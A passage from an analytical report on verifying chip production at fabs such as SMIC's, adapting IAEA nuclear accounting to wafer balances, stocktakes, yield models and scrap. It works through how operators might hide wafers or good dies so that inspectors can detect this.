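Reporting software turns the records in a fab's manufacturing execution system into charts for the managers, and INFICON's newsletter describes ten measures that it recommends for judging a fab's health. Several would interest an inspector:

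- Work in progress at each stage of production
- Weekly shipments of each product, compared with targets
- Moves in each shift
- Scrap and repeated work
- The share of lots on hold, and how long they have been waiting

The chart of work in progress divides the route through the fab into segments, each typically about a week long, so a three-month process has about 13. In the example fab, each segment should hold around 4,600 wafers, roughly the number the fab starts in a week. Wafers that start this week should appear one segment further along next week, less any scrap. If a segment holds 300 more wafers than the previous one could have supplied, the records contain an error or somebody has added wafers partway through the process.

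The match won't be exact, because some lots move faster than others. Fabs give urgent orders priority as "hot lots", and INFICON recommends keeping these below 5 per cent of work in progress. In the example, that would still allow up to 3,000 wafers, and an inspector would have to follow each hot lot individually.

With these records, inspectors could draw up a balance every week or even every shift. This would resemble near-real-time accounting at a reprocessing plant, except that nobody would have to estimate how much material was inside the equipment, because wafers can be counted.

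Frequent balances of this kind test the records only against each other. The operator controls the database and could give inspectors a version that leaves out certain lots. The charts would all agree because they would draw on the same incomplete data, so someone still has to count the wafers on the fab floor.

### Counting while the line runs

A nuclear operator may stop work for a stocktake, but a fab runs day and night. Stopping it would reduce output and could also harm wafers, because some steps must follow each other within a set time. Wafers that wait too long may need extra work or become scrap. INFICON calls such a limit a "time link" and lists avoiding missed time links as one sign of a healthy fab.

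Inspectors face a similar problem at power reactors. Some run for 18 months between refuellings, so a yearly inspection can fall when nobody can open the core. Inspectors then rely on the record of how the operator last loaded the core, which has stayed under seal since the previous inspection, according to the IAEA's glossary. They check the fuel when the operator next opens the core. Inspectors at a fab could treat wafers inside a machine in much the same way, but would usually wait only minutes or hours for them to come out.

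A stocktake in a running fab might go as follows:

1. Inspectors and the operator agree on a cutoff, such as midnight. The software produces a list of every wafer in progress at that moment, with its pod and location.
2. Teams check the pods in storage, including those on shelves near the ceiling.
3. They check pods on moving vehicles and wafers inside machines at their next stop.
4. They use the records to correct for wafers that started, finished or became scrap after midnight.

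Errors in the last step could easily produce a false alarm. The example fab starts about 670 wafers a day, or about 200 every seven hours. If the office closes its books at midnight and the floor team includes wafers started up to 7 a.m., the two figures will differ by about 200 wafers.

Most of the wafers would be easy to reach. Zaugg (2008), in *Single Wafer Management for Non Productive Wafers NPW*, reports that wafers in advanced fabs spent up to 70 per cent of their time waiting and about 10 per cent in processing. At those rates, about 6,000 of the 60,000 wafers in the example would be in processing at any moment, and perhaps 42,000 would be waiting. Zaugg worked for a company that sells wafer-handling equipment, so had a commercial reason to emphasise waiting. Still, a sample chart in INFICON's newsletter shows an even higher proportion at one group of cleaning machines, where lots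 queued for 14.8 of 16 days.

The fab would need at least 2,412 pods to hold 60,300 wafers, and more if some were only partly full. Opening a pod by hand would expose the wafers to dust, but a machine's loading port can open it in clean air and detect which slots are full. Inspectors could send a random selection of pods through a port and watch the result.

Inspectors would also have to prevent the operator from showing them the same wafers twice. The operator could move a pod that one team has checked to another part of the building to hide missing wafers there. The identifiers engraved on the wafers could serve the same purpose as the coloured labels in a nuclear stocktake, since the same number should never appear in two places.

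### Lots that split, repeat steps or leave the site

Engineers often split a lot to try a different setting on a few wafers, and sometimes merge the groups later. This changes the number of lots but not the number of wafers. Nuclear operators have a standard entry for this, which the IAEA calls rebatching. The operator records a decrease in one batch and a matching increase in another at the same time. If three wafers leave a lot of 25, the ledger shows minus three for the old lot and plus three for the new one.

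The IAEA also forbids two batches in the same area from sharing an identifier at the same time. The rule would be useful in a fab, where an operator might otherwise run two lots under one number and show inspectors the records of only one.

If a lithography pattern comes out misaligned, staff can strip off the light-sensitive coating and expose the wafer again, which is called rework. The wafer remains in progress throughout, so rework should not affect the balance, but it does add moves. An inspector who estimates output from machine activity must know how much of that activity was rework, or the estimate will be too high. An operator making secret wafers could exaggerate rework to explain why the machines were so busy.

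Staff may put a lot on hold while they investigate a fault, and it can then sit in storage for weeks. An operator could keep stolen wafers on the books by marking their lot as on hold, because nobody would expect it to move. Inspectors should therefore ask to see every lot that has been on hold unusually long.

Some wafers go to a laboratory. Leachman's survey found that chip makers often send low-yielding wafers for physical failure analysis, which may mean cutting them up. Others may go to a second fab for certain steps. Inspectors could compare the two sites' figures, as the IAEA does for nuclear shipments, but for wafers the difference should be zero. If one site sends 500 wafers and the other receives 498, two wafers are missing or someone miscounted.

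Wafers in transit during a stocktake are missing from both sites' floor counts. The sending site would have to list them on a separate line of its account until the receiving site confirmed their arrival. Otherwise, they would look like a loss.

### Wafers that never become products

A fab also contains many wafers that its owner never intends to sell as chips. Staff use monitor wafers to check a machine for dirt. They inspect a bare wafer, run it through the machine and inspect it again. Any new specks must have come from the machine, as Price, Sutherland and colleagues explain. Dummy wafers fill empty positions in a machine or help bring it to stable working conditions. The industry calls both kinds non-production wafers.

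Fabs reuse test wafers to save money. Chamness's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast* describes a mix of new test wafers and reclaimed ones, which specialist firms have cleaned and polished for another use. Price and colleagues note that each round of recycling makes the surface rougher. This makes small defects harder to see, which limits how often a fab can use the wafer for the most demanding checks.

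Fabs need more non-production wafers per product wafer as technology advances. The Chinese trade article *【芯观点】代工扩产、硅片涨价 再生晶圆量价齐升国产化加速* (爱集微) cites a market-research firm's estimate that fabs need 6 monitor and dummy wafers for every 10 product wafers at 65 nm, and 15 to 20 at 28 nm and below. The Taiwanese reclaim firm Phoenix Silicon gives a higher figure for newer chips, saying that chip makers use more than two reclaimed wafers to produce one 3 nm or 5 nm wafer (Taipei Times, 2025).

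Phoenix sells reclaimed wafers, so it may prefer a high number, but the two estimates are close. A 7 nm line probably needs 1.5 to 2 non-production wafers for each product wafer. The example fab starts 20,000 product wafers a month, so it would also use 30,000 to 40,000 non-production wafers for testing.

The stock of non-production wafers on the floor is also large. Zaugg reports that advanced fabs had more than half as many of them as wafers in progress. At that ratio, the example fab would have over 30,000, compared with the 200 that set off the alarm. The ratio dates from 2008 and may well be higher now, because newer processes need much more testing.

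Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008) was written by people working on a programme to help chip makers cut costs. It reported that fabs tracked product wafers closely and moved them automatically, while staff carried non-production wafers by hand and kept few records of them. A non-production wafer might be used for one kind of test, then for a less demanding one, and then go to an outside firm for polishing. Some sat in storage slots inside the machines.

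The article recommended giving every non-production wafer a permanent number and tracking it with the same software used for products. Reclaim firms would re-engrave the number after polishing. Many fabs have probably improved their records since then, because the wafers cost money. An inspection agreement could make this numbering compulsory.

Leaving non-production wafers out of the account would let an operator order blanks as test wafers and make chips on them, even if it might be simpler. The IAEA can exempt nuclear material from safeguards because of its use or its small quantity, and can later withdraw the exemption, but a fab uses non-production wafers in large quantities. Semiconductor Digest says their quality is almost the same as that of production wafers. The Chinese article puts the price of a monitor wafer at $50 to $70 and a production wafer at about $100, so using the cheaper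 blank might even save money if its quality was good enough.

It is better to give non-production wafers their own account within each balance area. If staff reclassify a product wafer as a test wafer, the two accounts should show a matching decrease and increase. Inspectors could also check the wafers by eye, since a monitor wafer is usually bare or covered with a plain film, while a product wafer soon has a visible grid of dies. Staff would need to explain any processor dies on wafers labeled as monitors. The check wouldn't work in the first few days of production, before the grid appears, and some legitimate test wafers also carry patterns.

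Reclaim firms also complicate the accounting because they handle wafers from many fabs. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Phoenix, one such firm, planned to double one plant's capacity to 600,000 wafers a month in 2026 and to add another plant of the same size. Unless these firms also kept accounts for inspectors, a fab could use 1,000 wafers for chips and claim it had sent them away as worn out.

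### Two buildings and a bridge

A balance area must include every place where wafers can go without passing a counting point, so it may not match the legal boundary of a fab. For example, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced processors, has an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between two of its fabs. They consider the two buildings effectively one fab.

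American export rules treat the two buildings as separate. One makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to it. The other officially runs only older processes and can import more equipment. Patel and colleagues suspect that the advanced line uses machines in the less restricted building. They present no record of particular wafers moving between the buildings, but it is hard to think of another reason to build an automated wafer track between two cleanrooms.

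Suppose inspectors drew a balance area around the advanced building alone. A wafer could start in the other building, cross the bridge for its most difficult steps, then return and ship from the other building's dock. It would never appear among the advanced building's starts or final shipments, so inspectors would miss it unless they recorded every crossing.

One solution is to make each building a separate area and put a counting point on the bridge. Each crossing would then be a shipment from one account and a receipt in the other. If 20,000 wafers a month each crossed ten times during production, that would make 200,000 crossings, or 8,000 trips by full pods. Software could handle that volume, but every late or missing entry would put both accounts out of balance.

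A single area around both buildings would be simpler, because movements over the bridge would no longer affect the balance. The IAEA's rules allow inspectors to combine several areas, even at different sites, if that suits their verification needs. Unlike a balance of bulk nuclear material, a wafer count wouldn't become less accurate over a larger area. Inspectors could still put a counter on the bridge to check the records, much as the IAEA verifies fuel moving in and out of a reactor core within a single area.

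The larger area would include wafers for older, unrestricted chips, so inspectors would need to know which process each lot was following. The owner would have to open both buildings to them. SMIC might also object because accepting a joint account would amount to admitting that the two buildings operate as one, and the second building could then lose its access to foreign machines.

Even a joint area might be too small. Patel and colleagues describe other pairs of Chinese fabs that stand next to each other or across a street but have different export status. A van could carry pods between them without a bridge. Patel and colleagues argue that regulators should treat fabs in China as interchangeable. Wafer accounting would then have to include every nearby plant that can perform some of the advanced steps.

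### Wafers with no entry

All these measures check wafers that appear somewhere in the records, but a wafer can enter production without anyone recording its start. Suppose the example fab secretly starts 500 extra wafers each month, and each takes three months to finish. About 1,500 hidden wafers will then be on the floor at any time, filling 60 pods.

A thorough stocktake could find the unrecorded wafers. The books would list 60,500 wafers and the team would count 62,000, which gives a MUF of minus 1,500. But a team that only confirms that each wafer on the operator's list exists will find all 60,500 and miss the other 1,500. Inspectors must also choose pods from the fab floor themselves and check whether each one has an entry in the list.

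The operator could keep hidden wafers out of the count by labelling them as test wafers, among the 30,000 or more already in the building, or by moving them to a neighbouring fab. Evasion would be even easier if the stocktake were annual and announced, because the operator could stop the secret starts three months beforehand and let the last hidden wafers finish before the inspectors arrived. That would leave nine months a year for secret starts, enough for 4,500 wafers. Monthly counts at unpredictable times would be much harder to evade, because each hidden wafer would be in the building for about three of them.

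The blank-wafer store might not show a shortage either. The operator could buy the extra blanks from a supplier outside the system and never enter them in the store's account. Or it could record them as worn-out test wafers, since 500 a month would be less than 2 per cent of the fab's normal use.

To find the hidden wafers, inspectors would need evidence from outside the ledger, such as the machines' own records. The balance would not reveal them because they would be missing from the recorded starts, the recorded shipments and the final count. The books would list 60,500 wafers, the inspectors would find 60,500, and MUF would be zero.

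## From wafers to working dies: yield as the uncertain term

Even if inspectors find every wafer a fab finishes, they won't know how many usable chips it has made. They can count the dies exactly, since every wafer of a product carries the same grid, but many dies on an advanced wafer fail. The operator's staff test which dies work, using the operator's machines and software, so inspectors must take the die yield on trust unless they have a way to check it.

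### Counting the dies

Inspectors who know a die's area can estimate how many will fit on a wafer before they see one:

**Dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)**

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, which take up a larger share of the wafer when dies are large.

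Huawei's Ascend processors, the leading Chinese AI chips, provide two realistic sizes. The research group Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. On a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives:

- 665 mm² die: 106.3 − 25.8 = about 80 dies
- 400 mm² die: 176.7 − 33.3 = about 143 dies

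The approximation slightly overestimates the number of dies per wafer because it ignores the gaps left for the saw and the unusable rim of the wafer. For a 360 mm² die it gives 161, while an example in WikiChip's *Yield* shows 150. The same proportional error for the 665 mm² die would be about five dies per wafer, or 100,000 a month in a fab that finishes 20,000 wafers. Inspectors should therefore count the dies on a real wafer, which takes a few minutes and stays valid until the layout changes.

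### Passing and failing

In WikiChip's example, 126 of the 150 dies work, so the die yield is 84 per cent. The overall yield is the die yield multiplied by the line yield, the share of chips that survive packaging, and the share that pass burn-in, which runs chips under stress to expose weak ones early.

At a die yield of 40 per cent, a wafer with 80 dies of the 910C's size gives 32 good ones, enough for 16 processors. Epoch AI assumes in its production estimates that 80 per cent of Ascend processors survive packaging, which would leave about 13.

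The balance equation cannot check the die yield. Every die the fab prints either passes or fails, so the pass and fail counts always add up to the total. If staff record a good die as a failure, the fail count is one too high, the pass count is one too low, and material unaccounted for (MUF) stays at zero.

The operator also has some freedom to decide what counts as working. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that a die can fail because of a defect or because it misses its target for frequency or voltage. A die too slow for the best model may run well at a lower speed, so the plant could sell it as a lesser product. A stricter target therefore lowers the reported yield even if the wafers are the same.

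### Predicting yield from defects

Inspectors might hope to calculate the yield for themselves. The simplest method is the Poisson model:

**Y = e^(−AD)**

Y is the die yield, A is the die's area in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Multiplying A by D gives the average number of fatal defects per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. With 0.138 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen for illustration, the two Ascend sizes come out as follows:

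- 665 mm² die: 6.65 × 0.138 = 0.918 defects on average, so 40 per cent work, or 32 of 80
- 400 mm² die: 4.00 × 0.138 = 0.552 defects on average, so 58 per cent work, or about 82 of 143

An equally clean production line would therefore get enough good dies from each wafer for 41 processors of the smaller design, compared with 16 of the larger one. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for the 950.

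In the Poisson model, defects land independently, with the same average density everywhere, and a single defect kills a die. According to Leachman's course notes, the model works well for dies of up to about 25 square millimetres with less than one expected defect each. For large dies it tends to predict too low a yield, because real defects cluster, and ten defects on the same die destroy one die instead of the ten they would destroy if each hit a different die.

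B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with clustering by letting the defect density itself vary. In the version that now carries Murphy's name, the density ranges from zero to twice its average, and values near the average are the most likely:

**Y = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²**

The negative binomial model lets the density follow a more flexible curve, the gamma distribution, and adds a number, α, for the degree of clustering:

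**Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)**

A small α means strong clustering. When α is 10 or more, the result is almost the same as the Poisson model's, and at 5 it is close to Murphy's. With the same 0.138 defects per square centimetre, the models predict these yields:

| Model | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 40% | 58% |
| Murphy | 43% | 59% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 47% | 61% |
| Negative binomial, α = 1 | 52% | 64% |

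For the larger die, the choice of model changes the predicted yield by 12 percentage points. In a fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month, that is nearly 200,000 dies.

Engineers can estimate α from the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of the number of defects per die, using α = μ² / (σ² − μ). As Leachman points out, yield and die area alone aren't enough to determine α, so inspectors would also need defect counts, which they would have to get from the operator whose yield they were trying to check. Inspectors can use a formula to expose an absurd claim, such as a 90 per cent yield on a dirty line, but it is too imprecise to show that a plausible claim is a few points too low.

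### Hiding 80,000 dies a month

A fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month with 80 dies on each makes 1.6 million dies. If 40 per cent of them work, it has 640,000 good ones. If the operator declares a yield of 35 per cent, it reports only 560,000 good dies and leaves out 80,000. Those would be enough for 40,000 two-die processors a month, before packaging losses.

Bad luck could not explain a gap of that size. If each die passes or fails independently, the standard deviation of the monthly total is:

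**√(1,600,000 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 620 dies**

The hidden dies amount to about 129 times that.

Real results vary more, because wafers in the same lot are affected by the same processing problems. Suppose the true yield of lots has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The month's 20,000 wafers make up 800 lots, so the standard deviation of the average yield is 10 / √800, or about 0.35 points. That is around 5,700 dies, still only a fourteenth of the number hidden.

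At Rokkasho, measurement error alone (σMUF) could hide a large loss of plutonium. In a fab, random variation would hide almost nothing, but a dishonest operator could exploit the inspectors' ignorance of the true yield. If they would believe any figure between 30 and 45 per cent, the operator can declare whichever one is convenient. Adding up more months of declarations would not help, because every month would contain the same false figure.

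### How much honest yields vary

Declared yield can fall from 40 to 35 per cent in a month even at an honest fab, and Leachman's analysis helps to explain why. It separates random losses, which come from a steady background of defects, from systematic ones, which follow a pattern. The pattern may be spatial, such as a ring of dead dies at the wafer's edge, or it may appear over time, such as a run of bad lots after a machine drifts out of adjustment.

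Leachman gives a worked example using a stacked wafer map, which shows how often the die at each position worked. This one covered 755 wafers of a single product:

1. Leachman set aside the edge and other weak areas, which left 372 positions.
2. The best of these positions worked on 57 per cent of the wafers.
3. Among 372 positions, luck alone would put the best about five points above the average. So if there had been only random defects, the yield would have been about 51.8 per cent.
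4. The actual average was 43.1 per cent, which is 83.2 per cent of 51.8. Systematic problems had therefore destroyed about a sixth of the dies that random defects would have spared.

In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and a colleague, C. Neil Berglund, surveyed fabs at five chip makers. For eight of the eleven products whose losses they split into systematic and random, the systematic losses were larger. Yields also varied widely between companies using the same generation of technology. At 180 nm, one company got a yield of 36 per cent on a die of 29 square millimetres, while another got 82 per cent on a die more than twice as large. The estimated density of random defects was 1.44 per square centimetre at the first company and 0.12 at the second.

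Yields also change quickly. The share of dies lost at the 180 nm fabs fell by an average of 6.5 per cent a month, ranging from 2.1 to 12 per cent. At the average rate, a 40 per cent yield would reach 45 per cent in about six weeks. At the fastest rate it would take three weeks, and at the slowest about four months.

Yields don't improve steadily either. Some companies told Leachman that apparently harmless changes to their water supply, solvents or cleaning steps had caused yields to crash. These figures come from technology more than 20 years old, but newer processes are unlikely to be steadier. Initial yields fell sharply between the 500 nm and 180 nm generations, and a 7 nm process has many more steps that can go wrong.

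A five-point change is therefore ordinary, and inspectors could not treat it as a sign of cheating. Instead of inventing a decline, a dishonest operator could hide just as many dies by declaring a flat yield while the real one improves.

### What outsiders know about Chinese yields

Published estimates of SMIC's yields come from banks, analysts and the press. Goldman Sachs puts the yield on SMIC's advanced processes at 23 per cent in 2026 and expects 50 per cent in 2030 and 75 per cent in 2035, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives a range of 20 to 40 per cent for the Ascend 910C without citing a source. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of roughly 20 per cent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips that uses SMIC's 7 nm process.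 By comparison, TSMC has exceeded 90 per cent at 7 nm on some chips, according to the South Korean newspaper Edaily.

Other assessments seem to contradict these. The research firm SemiAnalysis once credited the same SMIC process with "good yields". About two years later, the firm's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called SMIC's 7 nm-class yields poor, partly because dies as large as the Ascend's are hard to make.

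Much of the disagreement may come from die size, since the earlier article was about Huawei's return to making phones. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor measures about 140 mm², according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). In the Poisson model, a defect density that yields 20 per cent on a 665 mm² die yields 71 per cent on a die of the Kirin's size, and one that yields 40 per cent on the large die yields 82 per cent on the small one. The same production line can therefore have an acceptable yield for phone chips and a very poor one for AI chips. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights accepts that N+3, SMIC's newest process, can produce good phone chips, but expects low yields on much larger AI dies.

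The yield figures for SMIC's "5 nm" process differ even more. Wccftech discusses a rumour of 60 to 70 per cent, which a rival leaker dismissed as invented, while a press report reposted on SemiWiki put the expected yield at about 30 per cent. The label is also uncertain, since Hart uses it for N+3, which Ahmad and Wagner class as a third generation of 7 nm. A yield without a die size is of little use in judging the process, and Financial News gives no die size for Goldman Sachs's figure of 23 per cent either.

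In the example fab, yields of 20 and 40 per cent would mean 320,000 and 640,000 good dies a month. Public estimates are therefore much too vague to expose an understatement of five points. The operator could also understate yield by continuing to declare the 2026 figure as actual yield improved. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies a rise of nearly seven points a year until 2030, so the understatement would reach five points within about nine months.

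Inspectors can't reliably infer SMIC's output of good dies from Huawei's processor sales, which could be higher or lower. Some of the processors contain dies from elsewhere. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. They also expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could package, because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. SMIC's financial results offer only a hint about its yields. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) says that 7 nm yields reportedly weighed on SMIC's margins, but those margins also reflect its large sales of older chips.

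### Testing the same dies twice

The most direct check is for inspectors to watch a second test of wafers that the operator has already tested. It might work like this:

1. As the operator tests each wafer, the machine sends a copy of the results for every die to storage that the inspectors control.
2. The inspectors choose wafers at random after their copy is complete, so the operator cannot correct the records of the chosen ones.
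3. They watch the staff test these wafers again.
4. They compare the two sets of results die by die.

If the operator spreads a five-point understatement evenly, the records will list about four good dies on each 80-die wafer as failures, or about 80 false entries across 20 wafers. The operator could instead record all the good dies on some wafers as failures. Hiding 80,000 dies this way would take 2,500 wafers out of 20,000, and a random sample of 23 wafers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

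Comparing individual dies is much more powerful than comparing averages. Suppose inspectors checked only whether their sample's average yield matched the declared yield, and true yields varied from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They would need about 57 wafers for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the five-point gap, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

Tests done honestly will sometimes disagree too. The companies in Leachman's survey described faulty testers, errors in test programs and probes that made poor contact with the die, all of which made good dies look bad. Many of these errors left an obvious pattern, such as a whole row of failures. Timing errors were harder to spot. Engineers had often written the tests using early assumptions about how fast signals would travel through the chip, and when the real timing was slightly different, working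 dies could fail.

A dishonest operator could therefore use timing limits to defeat the second test. If the test program demands slightly more speed than the product needs, the same good dies will fail both times and the records will match. The staff could retest the rejects with the proper limits after the inspectors leave.

As a precaution, inspectors could keep a reference wafer whose good, bad and borderline dies they already know, much as the IAEA supplies measurement standards to nuclear plants, and run it through the tester before each visit's checks. The test program must not be able to recognise the wafer, or the operator could set it to apply the correct limits only during that test. Inspectors should also record each die's measured speed and voltage as well as whether it passed. A large group of "failures" just below the limit would suggest that the operator had set the limit too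 high or planned to use those dies for a second product.

The duplicate data are useful even for wafers that nobody tests again, because they prevent the operator from rewriting earlier results when questioned. But the inspectors' archive would be only as reliable as the machines and programs that supplied it.

### Wafer maps and other products

Inspectors could also search the archive for failure patterns that don't look natural. Genuine failures tend to cluster at the edge, in rings or in patches. If the operator picks good dies at random and records them as bad, the extra failures will spread evenly across the wafer, including its best areas. But an increase in random defects would produce much the same pattern.

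A method called windowing shows how closely false failures can resemble real ones. Engineers group neighbouring dies on a wafer map into pairs and treat each pair as one large die that works only if both halves do. They repeat this with groups of three, four and more, then plot yield against area. They attribute losses that grow with area to random defects and the rest to systematic causes. In the 665 mm² example, falsely failing one good die in eight at random would look like a rise in defect density from 0.138 to 0.158 per square centimetre. Failing entire wafers would look like a systematic loss. Inspectors can use the method to choose which of the operator's explanations to examine, but not to determine whether the failures are real.

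Physical evidence from production could help with that. Fabs scan some wafers for visible defects between steps, then compare the locations with the final test results to see which defects were fatal. Leachman recommends that fabs list every known cause of loss and add up the effects. In one example, the known causes together explain a loss of 44 per cent. They include edge problems (6 per cent), unusual bursts of particles (7 per cent) and ordinary random defects (23 per cent). Inspectors could ask for the same list. Dies falsely reported as failures would add to the unexplained loss, unless the operator also invented defects for them. The check would never be complete, because fabs scan only a sample of wafers and some fatal faults are invisible.

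The inspectors could also compare yields for different products made on the same line. Epoch AI calculates that if a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70 per cent, the same defect density implies a yield of only 12 per cent for an 800 mm² die. An operator who declared a high yield for phone chips, but a yield for AI chips far below what that defect density would imply, would have to explain why defects were so much denser on the AI chips.

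The comparison works best between dies of similar size, because the models' predictions diverge as the difference in size grows. From the same 70 per cent yield on the phone chip, the Poisson model predicts 18 per cent for a 665 mm² die, while the negative binomial model with strong clustering (α = 1) predicts 32 per cent. From a 58 per cent yield on a 400 mm² die, they predict 40 and 45 per cent for the 665 mm² die.

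A careful operator could keep the false figures consistent. In the Poisson model, these declarations would all fit the same invented defect density:

| Die area | True yield | Declared yield |
|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | 40% | 35% |
| 400 mm² | 58% | 53% |
| 140 mm² | 82% | 80% |

The false defect density is 14 per cent higher than the true one, but the true densities of two products can differ by more than that. In Leachman's survey, one company's two 350 nm products had densities of 0.11 and 0.19 per square centimetre, a difference of 73 per cent. Another company's two 250 nm products had 0.27 and 0.29, a difference of 7 per cent. Designs also vary in how sensitive they are to the same process, so the cross-product check would catch only crude lies.

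### Watching for drift

Inspectors could also keep a running total of the differences between expected and actual yields, as near-real-time accounting does for plutonium balances, and watch for a steady climb.

Applied to the declared yields alone, this would quickly reveal a sudden drop of five points, but an honest accident could cause the same drop. It would not detect an operator who understated the yield from the first day, because the declared series would contain no change. It also would not detect one who concealed a gradual improvement. Tokai's biased estimates of the plutonium in spent fuel went unnoticed for years for a similar reason.

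The test becomes more useful if inspectors feed in the differences between the declared yield and the yield of wafers they test themselves. If they test 20 wafers a month, and the variation between wafers is the same as before, an understatement of five points would have about a 62 per cent chance of triggering an alarm in a single month and about a 96 per cent chance over three months.

An operator who understated yield by one point would hide 16,000 dies a month. Inspectors relying on the running total would need about six years to detect this with the same confidence, and by then more than a million dies would be hidden. If they compared the same 20 wafers die by die, they would find about 16 false failures in the first month. They would still have to show that these exceeded the normal rate of disagreement between two tests done honestly, so they should measure that rate as soon as inspections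 begin.

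## Scrap, rejected dies and downgraded chips

At a die yield of 40 per cent, the example fab rejects 960,000 of the 1.6 million dies it makes each month. It also scraps about 900 wafers during production. An operator could hide good chips among these losses, so inspectors need rules for when the operator may remove an item from the books.

### How nuclear accounts treat losses

The IAEA's glossary distinguishes several kinds of loss:

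- **Measured discard:** material that the operator has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of in a form unsuitable for further nuclear use.
- **Retained waste:** material that the operator cannot recover for the time being and keeps in storage. It leaves the plant's inventory but stays on site and under safeguards.
- **Accidental loss:** an unintended and irretrievable loss in an operational accident. It shares a ledger code with theft.

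Nuclear material written off as a loss stays under safeguards until the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, has been diluted so much that it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or is "practicably irrecoverable". The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) explains that phrase to mean that recovering the material would cost more than producing similar material from scratch.

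The IAEA sets the strictest concentration limits for untreated waste and allows more nuclear material in waste that the operator has bound into cement or glass. It also caps the total amount of untreated waste that can leave safeguards. The cap may be a percentage of the plant's inventory or throughput, a percentage of a significant quantity for the whole country, or both.

After safeguards on treated waste end, the state must still tell the IAEA where the waste is and report any later move. Before trying to recover the material, it must notify the agency and put the material back under safeguards. The agency adopted its policy on ending safeguards for discards in mid-1994, according to *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards*, a conference paper from its safeguards department.

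### Diversion into D

Suppose a nuclear operator records 10 kg of plutonium in a set of waste drums but puts in only 8 kg and diverts the other 2 kg. The ledger balance and the plant's actual stock both fall by 10 kg, so material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. The IAEA calls this "diversion into D", where D is a statistic based on the difference between the operator's declarations and inspectors' measurements.

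To calculate D, inspectors measure a random sample of drums, compare the results with the records and scale the difference up to all the drums. In the glossary, the term also covers taking material out of a container without changing the records. In both cases, inspectors can discover the theft only by checking the contents.

Discards are especially useful to an operator who wants to cheat, because the operator can choose the figure. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" if nobody verifies them, since an operator can adjust them until material unaccounted for (MUF) reaches the desired value. In a fab, the operator might scrap 900 wafers, record 1,000 and secretly finish the other 100. The wafer account would still balance, and the 100 hidden wafers would carry 8,000 dies, about 3,200 of them good.

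The IAEA's waste guide describes a slower method, in which the operator deliberately runs a recovery process badly so that more nuclear material goes into the waste, understates how much is there, and extracts the material later. A fab operator could do the same by setting an overly strict speed threshold, so that good dies go to the reject store with genuine test records, and retrieving them months later.

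### What inspectors can check

The nuclear categories fit a fab's losses only roughly:

| Loss in the fab | Closest nuclear category | Can inspectors count it? | Can they weigh it? | Can they re-test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wafer | Accidental loss | Only if staff keep each wafer's pieces together | Yes | Only finished dies that are still whole |
| Misprocessed wafer | Scrap | Yes | Yes, but counting is better | Only if it is finished |
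| Wafer cut up for analysis | Measured discard | Yes, if the laboratory keeps the remains | Yes | Only the dies left intact |
| Die that fails the probe test | Retained waste | Yes | Yes, in batches | Yes |
| Chip that fails after packaging | Retained waste | Yes | Yes, but counting is better | Yes |

Broken wafers are the hardest to count. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 g, so if all 900 wafers scrapped in a month ended up as fragments in one bin, they would weigh about 115 kg. A scale with an error of 0.1 per cent could be wrong by 115 g, or nearly a whole wafer. Weighing also can't distinguish a processor wafer from a cheap blank, so an operator could hide missing processor wafers by adding broken test wafers to the bin. Staff should bag each wafer's pieces separately, including the piece that carries its engraved number.

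The stage at which a wafer breaks also matters, because production machines handle only whole wafers. A wafer that breaks halfway through the process will never yield a chip, but one that breaks after the last step may still carry dozens of working dies.

A misprocessed wafer is usually still in one piece, so the operator could record it as scrap but let it continue along the line. Inspectors would struggle to judge whether the reported fault was real, because an unfinished wafer has no working circuits to test. They don't need to judge this if they see the wafer destroyed, because it then can't produce chips whether or not it was faulty.

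Wafers that go to a laboratory need a more detailed entry. An engineer investigating a fault may cut up one die and leave the other 79 untouched. If the ledger writes off the whole wafer, those 79 intact dies are no longer accounted for. The laboratory should write off only what it destroys and send the rest to the reject store.

Packaged chips that fail are few but valuable. The example fab makes enough good dies for 320,000 two-die processors a month, and if 80 per cent survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, 64,000 fail each month. A package may fail because of a bad connection or faulty memory even though both processor dies work. If only one die works, the owner might still sell the package as a smaller processor. Inspectors should therefore count each failed package as two dies and some memory until somebody destroys it.

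### Why a rejected die is not waste

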